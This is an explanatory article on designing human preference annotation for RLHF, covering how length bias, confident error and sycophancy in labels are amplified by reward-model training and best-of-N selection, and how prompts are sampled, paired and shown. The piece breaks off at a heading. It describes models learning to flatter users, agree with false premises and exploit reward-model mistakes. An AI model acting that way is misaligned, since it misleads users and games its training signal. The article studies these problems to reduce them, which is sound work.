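# Annotation guidelines for human preference data that guard against length bias, confident error and agreeable framing

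## How annotators' habits become a model's habits

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as clarity, tact or usefulness. The people who judge, called annotators, usually work from a guideline, a set of written rules for choosing. Guidelines matter because annotators tend to choose the longer answer, the more confident one and the one that agrees with the person asking, even when it is no better. A model trained on their choices can end up with the same habits in a stronger form.

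### From choices to a score

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pre-training, where they learn to predict the next fragment of text across very large collections of documents. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes the result as a document generator, which continues text with whatever biases the documents carried. Post-training turns this generator into an assistant. It commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, followed by RLHF. In RLHF, annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by scoring each answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same labels. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health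 AI* (2026) notes that this common shortcut drops the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the pairs.

Those labels come as preference pairs, in which an annotator compares two answers to the same prompt and marks which is better, sometimes also grading how much better. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer need not be correct. Both answers can be wrong, and the label then records which was less wrong, clearer or safer. Training the reward model also discards much of what annotators report. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but the training step kept only which answer the annotator preferred.

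Turning verdicts into scores takes a statistical model, and the usual choice is one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of an annotator choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

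Here σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. Training searches for the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable. If annotators pick one answer over another in 60% of comparisons, the best-fitting difference between their scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The probabilities depend only on score differences, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them.

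The difference of 0.405 doesn't show why the annotators chose as they did. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that goes with the textbook, Lambert lists what the single number has to combine: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the annotator's psychology and culture and the design of the screen. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern (1947) would justify reducing all this to one score if people's preferences were complete and transitive and met its other conditions. Lambert argues that judgments about text meet essentially none of these conditions, since they change over time and with the framing of the question.

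### Three faults

Length bias is a preference for the longer answer beyond what its content justifies. In an example from Lambert's lecture, an annotator prefers an answer that adds that Paris has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower over one that says only "Paris." The definition mentions content because the extra facts might be useful to a child writing a school report, though they are padding for someone filling in a crossword.

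A confident error is a false statement made without any sign of doubt. Suppose a user asks when the Peace of Westphalia was signed. One answer says 1658 without hedging, while another correctly says 1648 but suggests checking the date. An annotator who neither knows the date nor looks it up can judge the answers only by their tone, which makes the wrong one seem more reliable.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising the user when the facts warrant correction or qualification, and agreeable framing is the wording that does this. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) describe a user who asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." The sycophantic answer first tells the user they are basically right, then describes the body converting muscle into fat. The corrective answer states that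 muscle cannot turn into fat, and that a person who eats too little may lose muscle because protein breaks down.

These faults occur together in real answers. The sycophantic answer about muscle is also a confident error, and it is shorter than the correction, at 33 words against 44. An annotator who prefers longer answers would choose the correct one for a bad reason, and the label would be the same as an informed annotator's.

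### How a small tilt grows

Shapira and colleagues show why a slight preference for agreement among annotators can become a much stronger one in the trained model. They treat the reinforcement learning stage as a trade-off between earning a high expected reward and staying close to the model as it was before this stage, which they call the base policy.

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

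The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's distribution of answers has moved from the base model's. The number β is the optimisation strength: the larger it is, the less the movement costs. (Many other papers use the same letter for the weight of the penalty, so that a larger β there means gentler training.) This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

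Training multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by e^(βr), then divides by Z so that the probabilities again add up to one. This changes how often each answer comes up, but adds no answer that the base model could not already give. Because the multiplier is exponential, even small differences in r can change the probabilities a lot.

From here the condition for a behaviour to increase follows in a line or two of algebra. Take any behaviour that an answer either shows or does not show, and let p be the share of the base model's answers that show it. Write m₁ for the average of e^(βr) over the answers that show it and m₀ for the average over the rest. Training then changes the share by

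$$\frac{p\,(1-p)}{Z}\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

The behaviour increases exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀, that is, when it is over-represented among the high-reward answers. The derivation also applies to behaviours other than sycophancy, such as stating falsehoods without hedging or giving answers above a certain length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) investigated the correlation between length and reward.

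In this example, annotators choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 60% of the time. If all agreeing answers share one reward and all correcting answers share another, the gap between the two rewards is 0.405. Since e^0.405 is 1.5, training at β = 1 multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by 1.5. A base model that agrees with a false premise 20% of the time will then agree 0.2 × 1.5 / (0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8) = 27% of the time. At β = 5 the multiplier is 1.5^5, about 7.6, and the model agrees 65% of the time. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for annotators who choose the agreeing answer only 55% of the time.

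| Optimisation strength β | Weight on agreeing answers (60% labels) | Agreement rate, 60% labels | Agreement rate, 55% labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 1.0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% | 23% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 36% | 27% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 65% | 41% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 94% | 65% |

At β = 1, a base model that agreed half the time would agree 60% of the time after training, the same rate at which annotators chose agreement. Stronger training would push its rate above theirs. Halving the tilt in the labels roughly doubles how much optimisation a developer can apply before reaching the same result, so a better guideline delays the problem but does not remove it. The result also depends on the starting rate. A base model that agrees with the false premise 1% of the time reaches only 7% at β = 5, because the factor p(1 − p) is small when the model almost always gives the correction.

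Developers can also apply a reward model without further training through best-of-N selection, in which the language model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward score. Shapira and colleagues prove a matching result for this case, with a power of the answer's reward rank in place of the exponential. In the example above, where every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, selection returns an agreeing answer whenever the batch contains one. That happens 59% of the time with four samples and 97% of the time with sixteen. The size of the tilt doesn't affect these figures, which would be the same if annotators had chosen agreement 51% of the time. Real rewards vary a good deal within each group, which weakens the effect.

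That variation also complicates the link to the labels. For very light training, the condition reduces to comparing the average rewards of agreeing and correcting answers. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the annotators correctly, the gap between these averages equals the average log-odds that annotators choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. Only mixed pairs, with one answer of each kind, can create this gap. But Shapira and colleagues prove with a counterexample that the share of mixed pairs in which annotators choose the agreeing answer is a poor guide to the gap's size or even its sign.

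For example, suppose 90% of agreeing answers are mild and beat the correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are crude flattery and win only 1% of the time. Annotators then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is −0.095 because the crude answers' heavy losses outweigh the mild answers' narrow wins. Very light training would lower the agreement rate slightly. Training at β = 1, however, would nearly eliminate the crude answers and make the mild ones more common, raising a model's agreement rate from 20% to 25%. A guideline that teaches annotators to reject blatant flattery but not polite flattery could produce this pattern.

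Shapira and colleagues analyse an ideal limit in which the reward model learns from unlimited comparisons and can assign any scores, and the optimiser reaches the exact solution. In practice, reward models learn from finite data, optimisers stop early, and language models find answers that exploit a reward model's mistakes. The Bradley–Terry assumption can also fail. In a second counterexample, the win rates among four answers fit no consistent set of scores. Annotators lean towards agreement by 0.316 in log-odds, yet the fitted reward is slightly lower for agreement.

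For imperfect fits, the paper proves only that a lean towards agreement in the labels carries over into the reward if it is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. In the 60/40 example, if all the win rates lie between 10% and 90%, the average error has to stay below about 3.6 percentage points for the guarantee to hold. The lean may well carry over despite a larger error, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

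### Tests on real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested whether actual reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from SycophancyEval, a public test set that draws on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, among other question collections. In each prompt, the user pushed the assistant away from the truth, either by suggesting an answer while claiming to be unsure or by challenging the assistant's earlier reply and asking whether it was sure. A language model wrote 128 answers to each prompt, 64 when told to support the user's stance and 64 when told to put factual accuracy first. Three open reward models, all trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

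The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The "are you sure" challenge produced slightly more such cases than the suggested answer, and the largest reward model did no better than the smallest. On the other 60–70% of prompts, the correction scored higher, so labels gathered from people do train a reward model to reward truth most of the time. But on the large minority of prompts where the agreeing answers score higher, optimisation will push a model towards agreement instead of correction.

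The second experiment tested that prediction. Shapira and colleagues sorted the prompts by whether the reward gap favoured agreement or correction, then applied best-of-N selection to a different model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. As N grew, sycophantic answers became more common on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less common where it favoured correction. They also compared the fine-tuned model with a public version trained further with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and found the PPO version more sycophantic. This comparison is weaker evidence because it involves a single pair of models and cannot isolate the effect of the labels from everything else in that training run.

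Some of the measured gap may have little to do with agreement. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so they may also differ in warmth, assertiveness or hedging, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or intensity of sentiment. A reward model that favours an encouraging tone would look as if it favoured agreement. The prompts are also uneven. In one printed example, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which leaves nothing to correct. The study also started with finished reward models and did not measure how the annotators behind them had chosen on mixed pairs. Its experiments therefore directly support the claim that a biased reward changes behaviour, but the claim that biased labels produce a biased reward rests on the theory.

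### Human preference data in 2026

Developers now have sources of reward besides human choices. Where a program can check the answer, as with a mathematical result or an instruction to start every sentence with the letter g, they can reward correctness directly, which is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. For everything else, *JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of ways to judge quality, names two dominant forms of supervision: preferences between answers, and rubrics that score an answer against a list of criteria. The judge can also be another language model, as in reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model picks the better answer according to written principles. Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the best-known example.

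Cost pushes teams in this direction. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for human preference data costs about $500,000 and takes perhaps six weeks to deliver, and that much of the early batches is thrown away.

Shapira and colleagues read their result as support for feedback that does not come from people. The reweighting formula supports this only in part, because it holds for any reward, whatever its source. If an AI judge favours length or agreement, training amplifies that bias in the same way. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), warns that bias or overconfidence in the AI judge can distort the objective, and says this is why many systems keep some human supervision.

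The companies' own documents confirm that human choices are still used but give almost no detail. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, Anthropic writes that crowd workers help to improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. The passage doesn't include the number of workers or comparisons, the guidelines, or how often annotators agree. *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi's commentary on the model card for an earlier Anthropic model, reports a mixture of human and AI feedback. According to Lambert, the balance between the two in the industry's latest models is unknown.

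A second set of documents comes from Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, which obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" as one type of content and mentions feedback that users send by thumbs buttons. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes data that vendors and experienced professionals created, but does not mention preference data. In AI Accountability Lab's wider survey, *GPAI Training Transparency*, researchers found 80 such summaries, complained of vague and incomplete information, and could not find a summary for 46 models.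 The summaries cover what went into training, so even a complete one might not describe how annotators were instructed.

Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and that the largest recent releases of such data are Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets. Laboratories normally don't publish the instructions their annotators follow. One of the first exceptions was OpenAI's guideline for its early model InstructGPT, published in 2022. The guideline later disappeared from the web, and Lambert now hosts a recovered copy. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* cites a review of major RLHF papers which found that most methodology sections gave no statistics on agreement between annotators, so readers cannot tell whether a second annotator would have made the same choices.

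## Choosing the prompts from real traffic

The best-documented preference collections take most of their prompts from real traffic, meaning prompts that people sent to a deployed system for their own purposes. A reward model learns its scores from answers to the prompts in its training set, so it extrapolates when it scores answers to requests unlike those. Reinforcement learning will still push the language model towards whatever scores highly on such requests.

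*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives some indirect evidence of how much the prompts matter. It compares OpenAI's InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two public compilations of language tasks. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, annotators preferred InstructGPT to a common baseline 73.4% of the time, against 29.8% for the FLAN version and 26.8% for the T0 version. The FLAN and T0 versions weren't trained on human preferences, so the prompts can't account for the whole gap. InstructGPT also handled French instructions and questions about code, though these made up a tiny part of its training data. It did worse with false premises. For example, when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the training set had too few such prompts, but they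 didn't test this.

### What invented prompts may lack

Prompts written by annotators or language models avoid most of the problems with consent and personal data, but they may lack the half-stated beliefs that invite flattery or confident error. One Reddit user asked why people don't get burned in saunas if water has to reach 100 degrees to become steam. The question contains a mistaken belief, and an answer that accepts it is both confidently wrong and sycophantic.

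*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) studied questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. Two annotators read each question alongside its most upvoted reply, with a third to break ties, and found false presuppositions in 25% of the questions. In a sample of 50 such questions, 44% rested on a property or causal link that the asker had mostly implied rather than stated. The rate depends on the definition. Another team had found 10% on the same forum because it didn't count questions whose premise the reply rejected only in part. In an older, aggressively filtered question set, the rate was below 5%, which suggests that filtering a log can remove the prompts a developer most needs.

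In medicine, *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) started from 33,090 patient questions that verified clinicians had answered on Reddit. A language model summarised the question each patient asked and the question the clinician answered, then flagged pairs where the two differed. After exclusions, 1,103 questions remained, or 3.3%. In one of them, a patient who had found a small lump under an armpit asked for the best lymphoma treatments. The true share may well be higher. A physician who checked 60 unflagged cases found one the pipeline had missed, and the same rate across the other 32,000 or so questions would mean about 530 more.

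Mistaken beliefs also turn up in chatbot logs. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), human annotators confirmed at least one likely misconception in 450 of 754 programming conversations (60%) that a language model had flagged as suspicious. Because the conversations were preselected, this rate doesn't measure how common such misconceptions are overall.

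There is much less evidence that invented prompts are worse. Yu and colleagues say only that they "think" hand-written false-premise questions would differ significantly from natural ones. Sambara and colleagues argue that synthetic patient questions represent specific kinds of error, so a model could handle them well and still fail real patients. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) shows how questions can become this narrow. Its instructions tell a language model to write questions that subtly hide a known myth and are hard enough to mislead a model. The resulting questions may be excellent tests, but their mix reflects a list of myths and one idea of difficulty.

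Machine-written prompts can also fail to apply pressure in the intended way. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) generated prompts that were each meant to use an assigned tactic, such as flattery or an appeal to authority. Two automated judges, which were not given the assignments, both detected the intended tactic in 75.7% of 210 prompts, but both rated it as the dominant tactic in only 23.3%.

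None of these studies compared questions from a real log with questions people invented on the same topics. There is good evidence that real questions contain many mistakes. The case for using real prompts also assumes that people inventing questions would not reproduce those mistakes, which is plausible but untested.

InstructGPT's reward-model training set held 26,584 customer prompts and 6,623 written by annotators, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI asked annotators to write prompts because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, and it needed such prompts to train the first instruction-following model. Some of the annotators' prompts were arbitrary tasks, some combined an instruction with several worked examples, and others were based on uses that people had described when applying for access. In the supervised fine-tuning data, the median length was 324 tokens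 for annotator-written prompts and 67 for customer prompts, at least partly because of the worked examples. For the reinforcement learning stage, OpenAI used only customer prompts.

### From a log to a usable pool

A developer with a deployed product can use its own traffic. Everyone else depends on public logs, and more of these have become available since InstructGPT. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) describes how several of them were created, and *ShareChat* (2025) adds a newer one.

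| Log | How the conversations got there | Period |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Users shared their ChatGPT conversations on a website | Up to April 2023 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors used a free demonstration site and Chatbot Arena | April to August 2023 |
| WildChat-1M | Users got free access to GPT models and agreed to share their chats | Up to April 2024 |
| WildChat-4.8M | Same arrangement, with newer models | Up to July 2025 |
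| Arena | Users compared two models' answers | April to July 2025 |
| ShareChat | Users created public links on several chatbot platforms | Published December 2025 |

The first requirement is consent from the people who wrote the prompts. OpenAI notified customers that it might train future models on their prompts whenever they switched to an InstructGPT model on its Playground, a web page for trying out models. It left out traffic from customers' live products, where informed consent was harder to get. Public links are weaker evidence of consent, since someone who shares a chat to amuse a friend has not clearly agreed to its use in training a model. *ShareChat* releases its data for non-commercial research only and requires anyone who uses it to respect the original platforms' terms.

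Even people who explicitly consent to share their conversations may be unable to withdraw them later. The students who gave researchers their ChatGPT histories for *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) could leave the study at any time, but they could not have their donated histories deleted on request, because the researchers had improved anonymity by keeping no link between person and data. A team should decide before collection whether to offer this stronger anonymity or deletion on request, and tell people which it chose.

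Removing personal data requires deleting more than names and e-mail addresses, because a rare job and a small town can together identify someone. OpenAI dropped training prompts that contained personal data. This is safe, but it discards prompts about people's own lives, where they are likely to express mistaken beliefs about themselves. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test set built from real emotional conversations, instead replaces relatives and colleagues with their roles. Suppose a user writes, "My sister Ingrid, the pharmacist in Vardø, says antibiotics will clear my flu faster." The edited prompt would read, "My sister, a pharmacist, says antibiotics will clear my flu faster." This keeps the false claim and the sister's authority, which might lead a model to agree with the claim.

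Duplicates can make up a large share of a public log. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) started with 3,199,860 WildChat-4.8M conversations, and removing exact copies left 2,869,082. Further cuts for overlap with the older WildChat-1M and for language left 1,016,665 English conversations. A filter for frequently repeated seven-word sequences then removed three-quarters of these, leaving 247,830. Much of this repetition comes from programs. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, traced sudden spikes in the log to large numbers of identical templates for jobs such as translation. But a phrase filter can also remove a common worry that many people express in the same words, so someone should read a sample of the conversations it removes.

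A cap per user keeps a few heavy users from dominating the reward model's training data. Hicke and Tomlinson excluded internet addresses that had more than 161 conversations or that looked like shared networks. This removed 3,099 addresses, under 0.2% of the total, which accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the log. OpenAI's cap was about 200 prompts, applied per user ID according to the main text of its paper but per organisation according to the appendix. A firm with 50 users could contribute 10,000 prompts under the first rule and 200 under the second.

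Training and test prompts should come from different users. People repeat their own phrasing and tasks, and Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual habits hardly changed over months of use. If one user's prompts appear in both sets, the test partly measures how well the reward model has learned that user's habits. OpenAI split its data by customer. It averaged 5.35 customer prompts per customer in the reward-model training set and 27.96 in the validation set, which implies roughly 5,000 customers in the first and only about 500 in the second, so a few hundred customers determined most of the validation result. Yu and colleagues instead split by date, training on earlier questions and testing on those from the second half of 2019. This measures how well a model handles newer questions. A large log has enough data for both kinds of test.

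### Why a random sample falls short

A random sample from the cleaned pool has roughly the same mix of prompts as the traffic, so rare kinds of prompt stay rare. Requests to generate text made up 45.6% of the prompts from InstructGPT's customers, while annotators marked only 1.1% of the reward-model training prompts as requests for moral judgment. Stratified sampling instead divides the pool into groups, or strata, and draws a chosen number of prompts from each.

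Suppose 3% of the prompts in a log contain a false premise. A random sample of 10,000 prompts will include about 300 of them. If the developer raises their share to 15%, the sample will include 1,500. To estimate a figure for the traffic as a whole, the developer can then weight the prompts in each group by the group's share of the traffic divided by its share of the sample.

| Stratum | Share of traffic | Random sample | Stratified sample | Weight | Weighted count |
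|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 3% | 300 | 1,500 | 0.03 / 0.15 = 0.2 | 300 |
| All other prompts | 97% | 9,700 | 8,500 | 0.97 / 0.85 = 1.14 | 9,700 |

The larger stratum makes a small preference for agreeing answers detectable. Suppose every false-premise prompt yields one pair with an agreeing and a correcting answer, and annotators choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. With 300 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 5.7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with no preference. With 1,500 pairs, the margin falls to 2.5 points. In practice, many prompts will produce two agreeing answers or two corrections, which is another reason to start with many prompts. The larger stratum does make estimates for the whole sample somewhat less precise, since a weighted average over that sample is about as precise as an average from 8,985 random prompts.

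Whether to apply the weights during training is a separate decision. Training with a weight of 0.2 shows the reward model more varied false premises but gives them no more total influence than they had in the traffic. Training without the weights gives correction more influence. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing preference data by the validity of the user's claim, the user's openness to disagreement and the type of content, then reweighting it so that pressure to agree doesn't concentrate where correction is needed. They also warn that if most claims in the prompts are true, annotators will rightly reward agreement, and the model may learn that agreement is rewarded in general. They based this advice on an analysis of existing datasets and did not test it by training a model on rebalanced data.

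Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a recent example of stratified sampling. It takes general and scientific prompts from WildChat-1M, stratified by topic and complexity, and coding and multilingual prompts from ShareGPT, stratified by language. Its 40,476 samples are 46% general, 22% code, 20% multilingual and 12% scientific or technical. None of these strata depends on whether the user is mistaken, since a simple cooking question can contain a false premise as easily as a hard physics question. Wang and colleagues also replaced ChatGPT's earlier turns in longer conversations with text from other models. A user's follow-up may then object to a mistake that is no longer there, so anyone studying how models respond to pushback should check such prompts by hand.

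Finding cases for a rare stratum is harder than sampling them. A classifier can do the first pass, but most of what it flags may be wrong. *Empty Commitments* (2026) searched WildChat for cases where a chatbot without tools promised something it could not deliver, and when people checked 49 of the flagged promises, only 7 were real. Most of the rest came from stories, e-mails and similar text that users had asked for, or from a model describing what it would do later in the same reply. At that precision, a stratum of 1,500 flagged prompts would contain about 214 true cases. Sambara and colleagues did far better, with 7 mistakes in 300 flagged cases, but their pipeline could compare each question with a clinician's answer. An ordinary chat log has only a chatbot's reply, which may have accepted the question's premise.

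Flagging errors don't make the weights wrong as long as the developer calculates them from the share of traffic that was flagged, including prompts flagged by mistake. The errors do waste the extra sampling, so it makes sense to have a person check a few hundred flags before paying annotators to compare answers.

### Who is missing, and how quickly logs age

Stratification can't supply people who never appear in the log. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Even among people active on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot, creative writing 21.6% and 3.5%, and travel 0.6% and 3.2%. Copilot is tied to a search engine and has its own bias, so neither log represents the public neutrally. InstructGPT's customers were a narrower group still.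 For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which tilted the group towards the company's networks. Roughly 96% of the prompts from these customers and the annotators were in English.

The mix of tasks also changes over time. Over six months of 2024, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of Copilot tasks, and text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Hicke and Tomlinson attribute such changes mainly to new users with different habits, so following the same people over time would largely miss these shifts. The fall in lookups matters for confident error because a sample weighted to January's traffic would give factual questions too much weight by the autumn.

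Old prompts may also be easier. HelpSteer3's multilingual annotators reported smaller differences between answers than its other annotators. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because people in early 2023 expected less of chatbots and asked simpler things. But a different vendor supplied the multilingual annotators, which could explain the result equally well. The remedy is to refresh the sample regularly and record each prompt's date, so that an audit can compare old prompts with new ones.

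### Taking the prompt without the vote

Some logs also record which answer the user preferred. Using that choice as the label is author-coupled labelling, in which the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. This helps because only that person knows what the question was for. InstructGPT's annotators had to guess the intent and skip prompts that were too unclear.

The same person has trouble noticing their own mistaken belief. In a small fact-checked set of conversations, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found two cases where a user picked the answer with the most errors, and another where a user dismissed accurate statements about Covid vaccines as propaganda. By contrast, a user who knew Italian comics well questioned the model until it invented something.

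Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar weakness in votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare models on their own questions. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset of paid annotators' choices from five countries, the margin was −2.3 points. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and models, so the difference can't be attributed to who voted. User votes still carry a known risk. OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update in 2025 after adding users' thumbs ratings to its training signal.

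Recorded choices can also mean the opposite of what a later developer assumes. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* notes that in one part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early preference dataset, crowd workers tried to provoke harmful answers and then selected the more harmful one. A developer can keep the prompts from such a source, discard the choices, and give annotators new answers to compare, with time to check the facts.

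## Building the pairs and showing them in random order

Developers usually take both answers to a sampled prompt from the model they are training or a closely related one. Lambert calls this "on-policy" data in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook. Every model has its own patterns of writing, and the reward model will later score the answers of the model being trained. A reward model trained on pairs from a much weaker model may learn to penalise broken grammar and refusals, which won't help it choose between two fluent answers that give different dates.

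Training changes the model, so answers collected at the start go out of date. Meta collected the preference data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. Lambert cites research in which on-policy data, meaning answers from the model being trained, worked better than popular datasets that pool answers from many models, but he says the need for such data is not well documented.

The makers of a public dataset can't know which models other people will train on it, so variety in the answers is useful. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues took answers from 17 models of widely different sizes and always paired answers from two different models. But if the stronger model also writes more, the labels will reward length along with quality. Two answers from the same model differ less in length and quality, though they can be hard to tell apart. As an example of how noisy these choices can be,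 Lambert prints a pair that ChatGPT once offered him, with nearly the same content in both answers.

Pairs from a single model may also lack the contrast that a developer wants annotators to judge. Suppose the model accepts a false premise 20% of the time. Two independent answers then form a mixed pair, with one agreeing and one correcting, in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of cases, so 1,500 false-premise prompts yield about 480 mixed pairs. If the developer samples four answers to each prompt, 59% will have at least one answer of each kind, enough for about 880 mixed pairs, though someone still has to find them. If the model accepts the premise only 1% of the time, two answers per prompt would give about 30 mixed pairs.

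Developers can make the two answers in a pair differ by giving the model different instructions for each, but the instructions may change more than intended. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told models to sound cautious and uncertain, and the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. Many pairs built this way would compare an answer with a refusal instead of a confident answer with a hedged one.

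### Hiding the source of each answer

Annotators who can see which model wrote an answer may judge the model's reputation instead of the answer's content. The evidence for this comes from automated judges. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) had language models compare answers under neutral aliases and again under the real model names. When each pair was shown in both orders, GPT-4 chose the first answer both times for 17% of pairs with aliases and 46% with real names.

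Koo and colleagues didn't repeat this test with people because they thought names were unlikely to affect them, but their other experiments give some reason for doubt. They told annotators that 85% of people preferred one of the answers, then showed the same pair again with the claim attached to the other answer. Annotators chose the answer with the claim both times in 47% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from random choice. With a meaningless remark, such as that one system likes apples and oranges, the figure was 35%. A famous name is at least as informative as either remark, so it is safer to hide names, vote counts and anything else that isn't part of the answer.

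Aliases can also bias annotators if they stay the same across prompts. An annotator who liked "System A" on the last five prompts may judge it more leniently on the sixth. Labels that refer only to screen position avoid this, though they won't disguise a model with a recognisable style. Lambert notes that people may think a reasoning model less intelligent if it replies too fast. Generating both answers in advance and showing them complete removes that cue.

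### Choosing the response scale

Annotators can rate each answer separately or choose between the two. Stureborg, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions*, tried both methods. Their language models answered worries about vaccines by appealing to an opinion the reader already held, for example by linking a worry about side effects to strong support for the military. Crowd workers judged how well the replies did this, either by rating a single reply from 1 to 5 or by comparing two replies, which they could call equal.

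Annotators agreed on 57.3% of the comparisons and 44.2% of the ratings. Ratings left 19.5% of pairs tied, against 8.5% when annotators compared the replies directly. Having fewer ties raises the agreement expected by chance. If the ratings were first turned into preferences, and the untied choices split evenly between the two replies, chance alone would give about 43% agreement for comparisons and 36% for ratings. That would account for roughly half of the 13-point gap. The other half is not necessarily due to the rating scale, because the conditions also differed in whether annotators could see a second reply.

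Hosking and colleagues showed annotators two answers together and had them rate each one. They followed an earlier study, which found that people agreed most when they gave absolute ratings with several answers in view. Seeing the alternatives may therefore matter as much as the form of the question.

Stureborg and colleagues kept using comparisons in their second round, where agreement rose to 73.2%. They invited back only the top 8% of workers, based on their scores on tutorial examples. They also raised pay from $15–20 to $25–30 an hour, offered $100 bonuses to the best-performing quarter of workers and sent workers feedback during the job. The replies changed too, because larger versions replaced some of the models that wrote them. The gain shows what a team can achieve by combining these changes, but not how much selection or feedback contributed.

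*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) shows mathematically that ratings can also reverse a preference through rounding. Suppose an annotator privately values answers on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and always rounds up. Model X's answers are all worth 2.1, so each gets a 3. Half of model Y's answers are worth 2.0 and half are worth 3.0, so they get 2s and 3s. Y's answers are better on average (2.5 against 2.1), but X gets the higher average rating (3 against 2.5). Annotators may also use different parts of the scale, so a 4 from one person can mean the same as a 2 from another.

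Simple choices between two responses also lose information. They can make a model that wins most comparisons narrowly but sometimes fails disastrously look better than one that is reliably decent. A scale with degrees of preference records how strongly annotators prefer a response, although standard Bradley–Terry training ignores this. The degrees annotators choose can also reflect how their vendor trained them, as may have happened with HelpSteer3's multilingual data.

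Opinions differ on whether to let annotators mark a tie. If they can't, those who see no difference must still choose, and may go by length, tone or position. But a tie option lets annotators avoid hard decisions, and a tie between a fluent false answer and a dull true one may only mean that nobody checked the facts. HelpSteer3's six-step scale had no tie, though annotators could mark both answers as invalid. Some pairs still ended up tied when Wang and colleagues averaged the three closest gradings for each pair and rounded the result. They published those pairs but left them out of reward-model training. A team that wants to know which pairs are too close to call can offer a tie and likewise exclude the tied pairs from training.

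### Position bias in people

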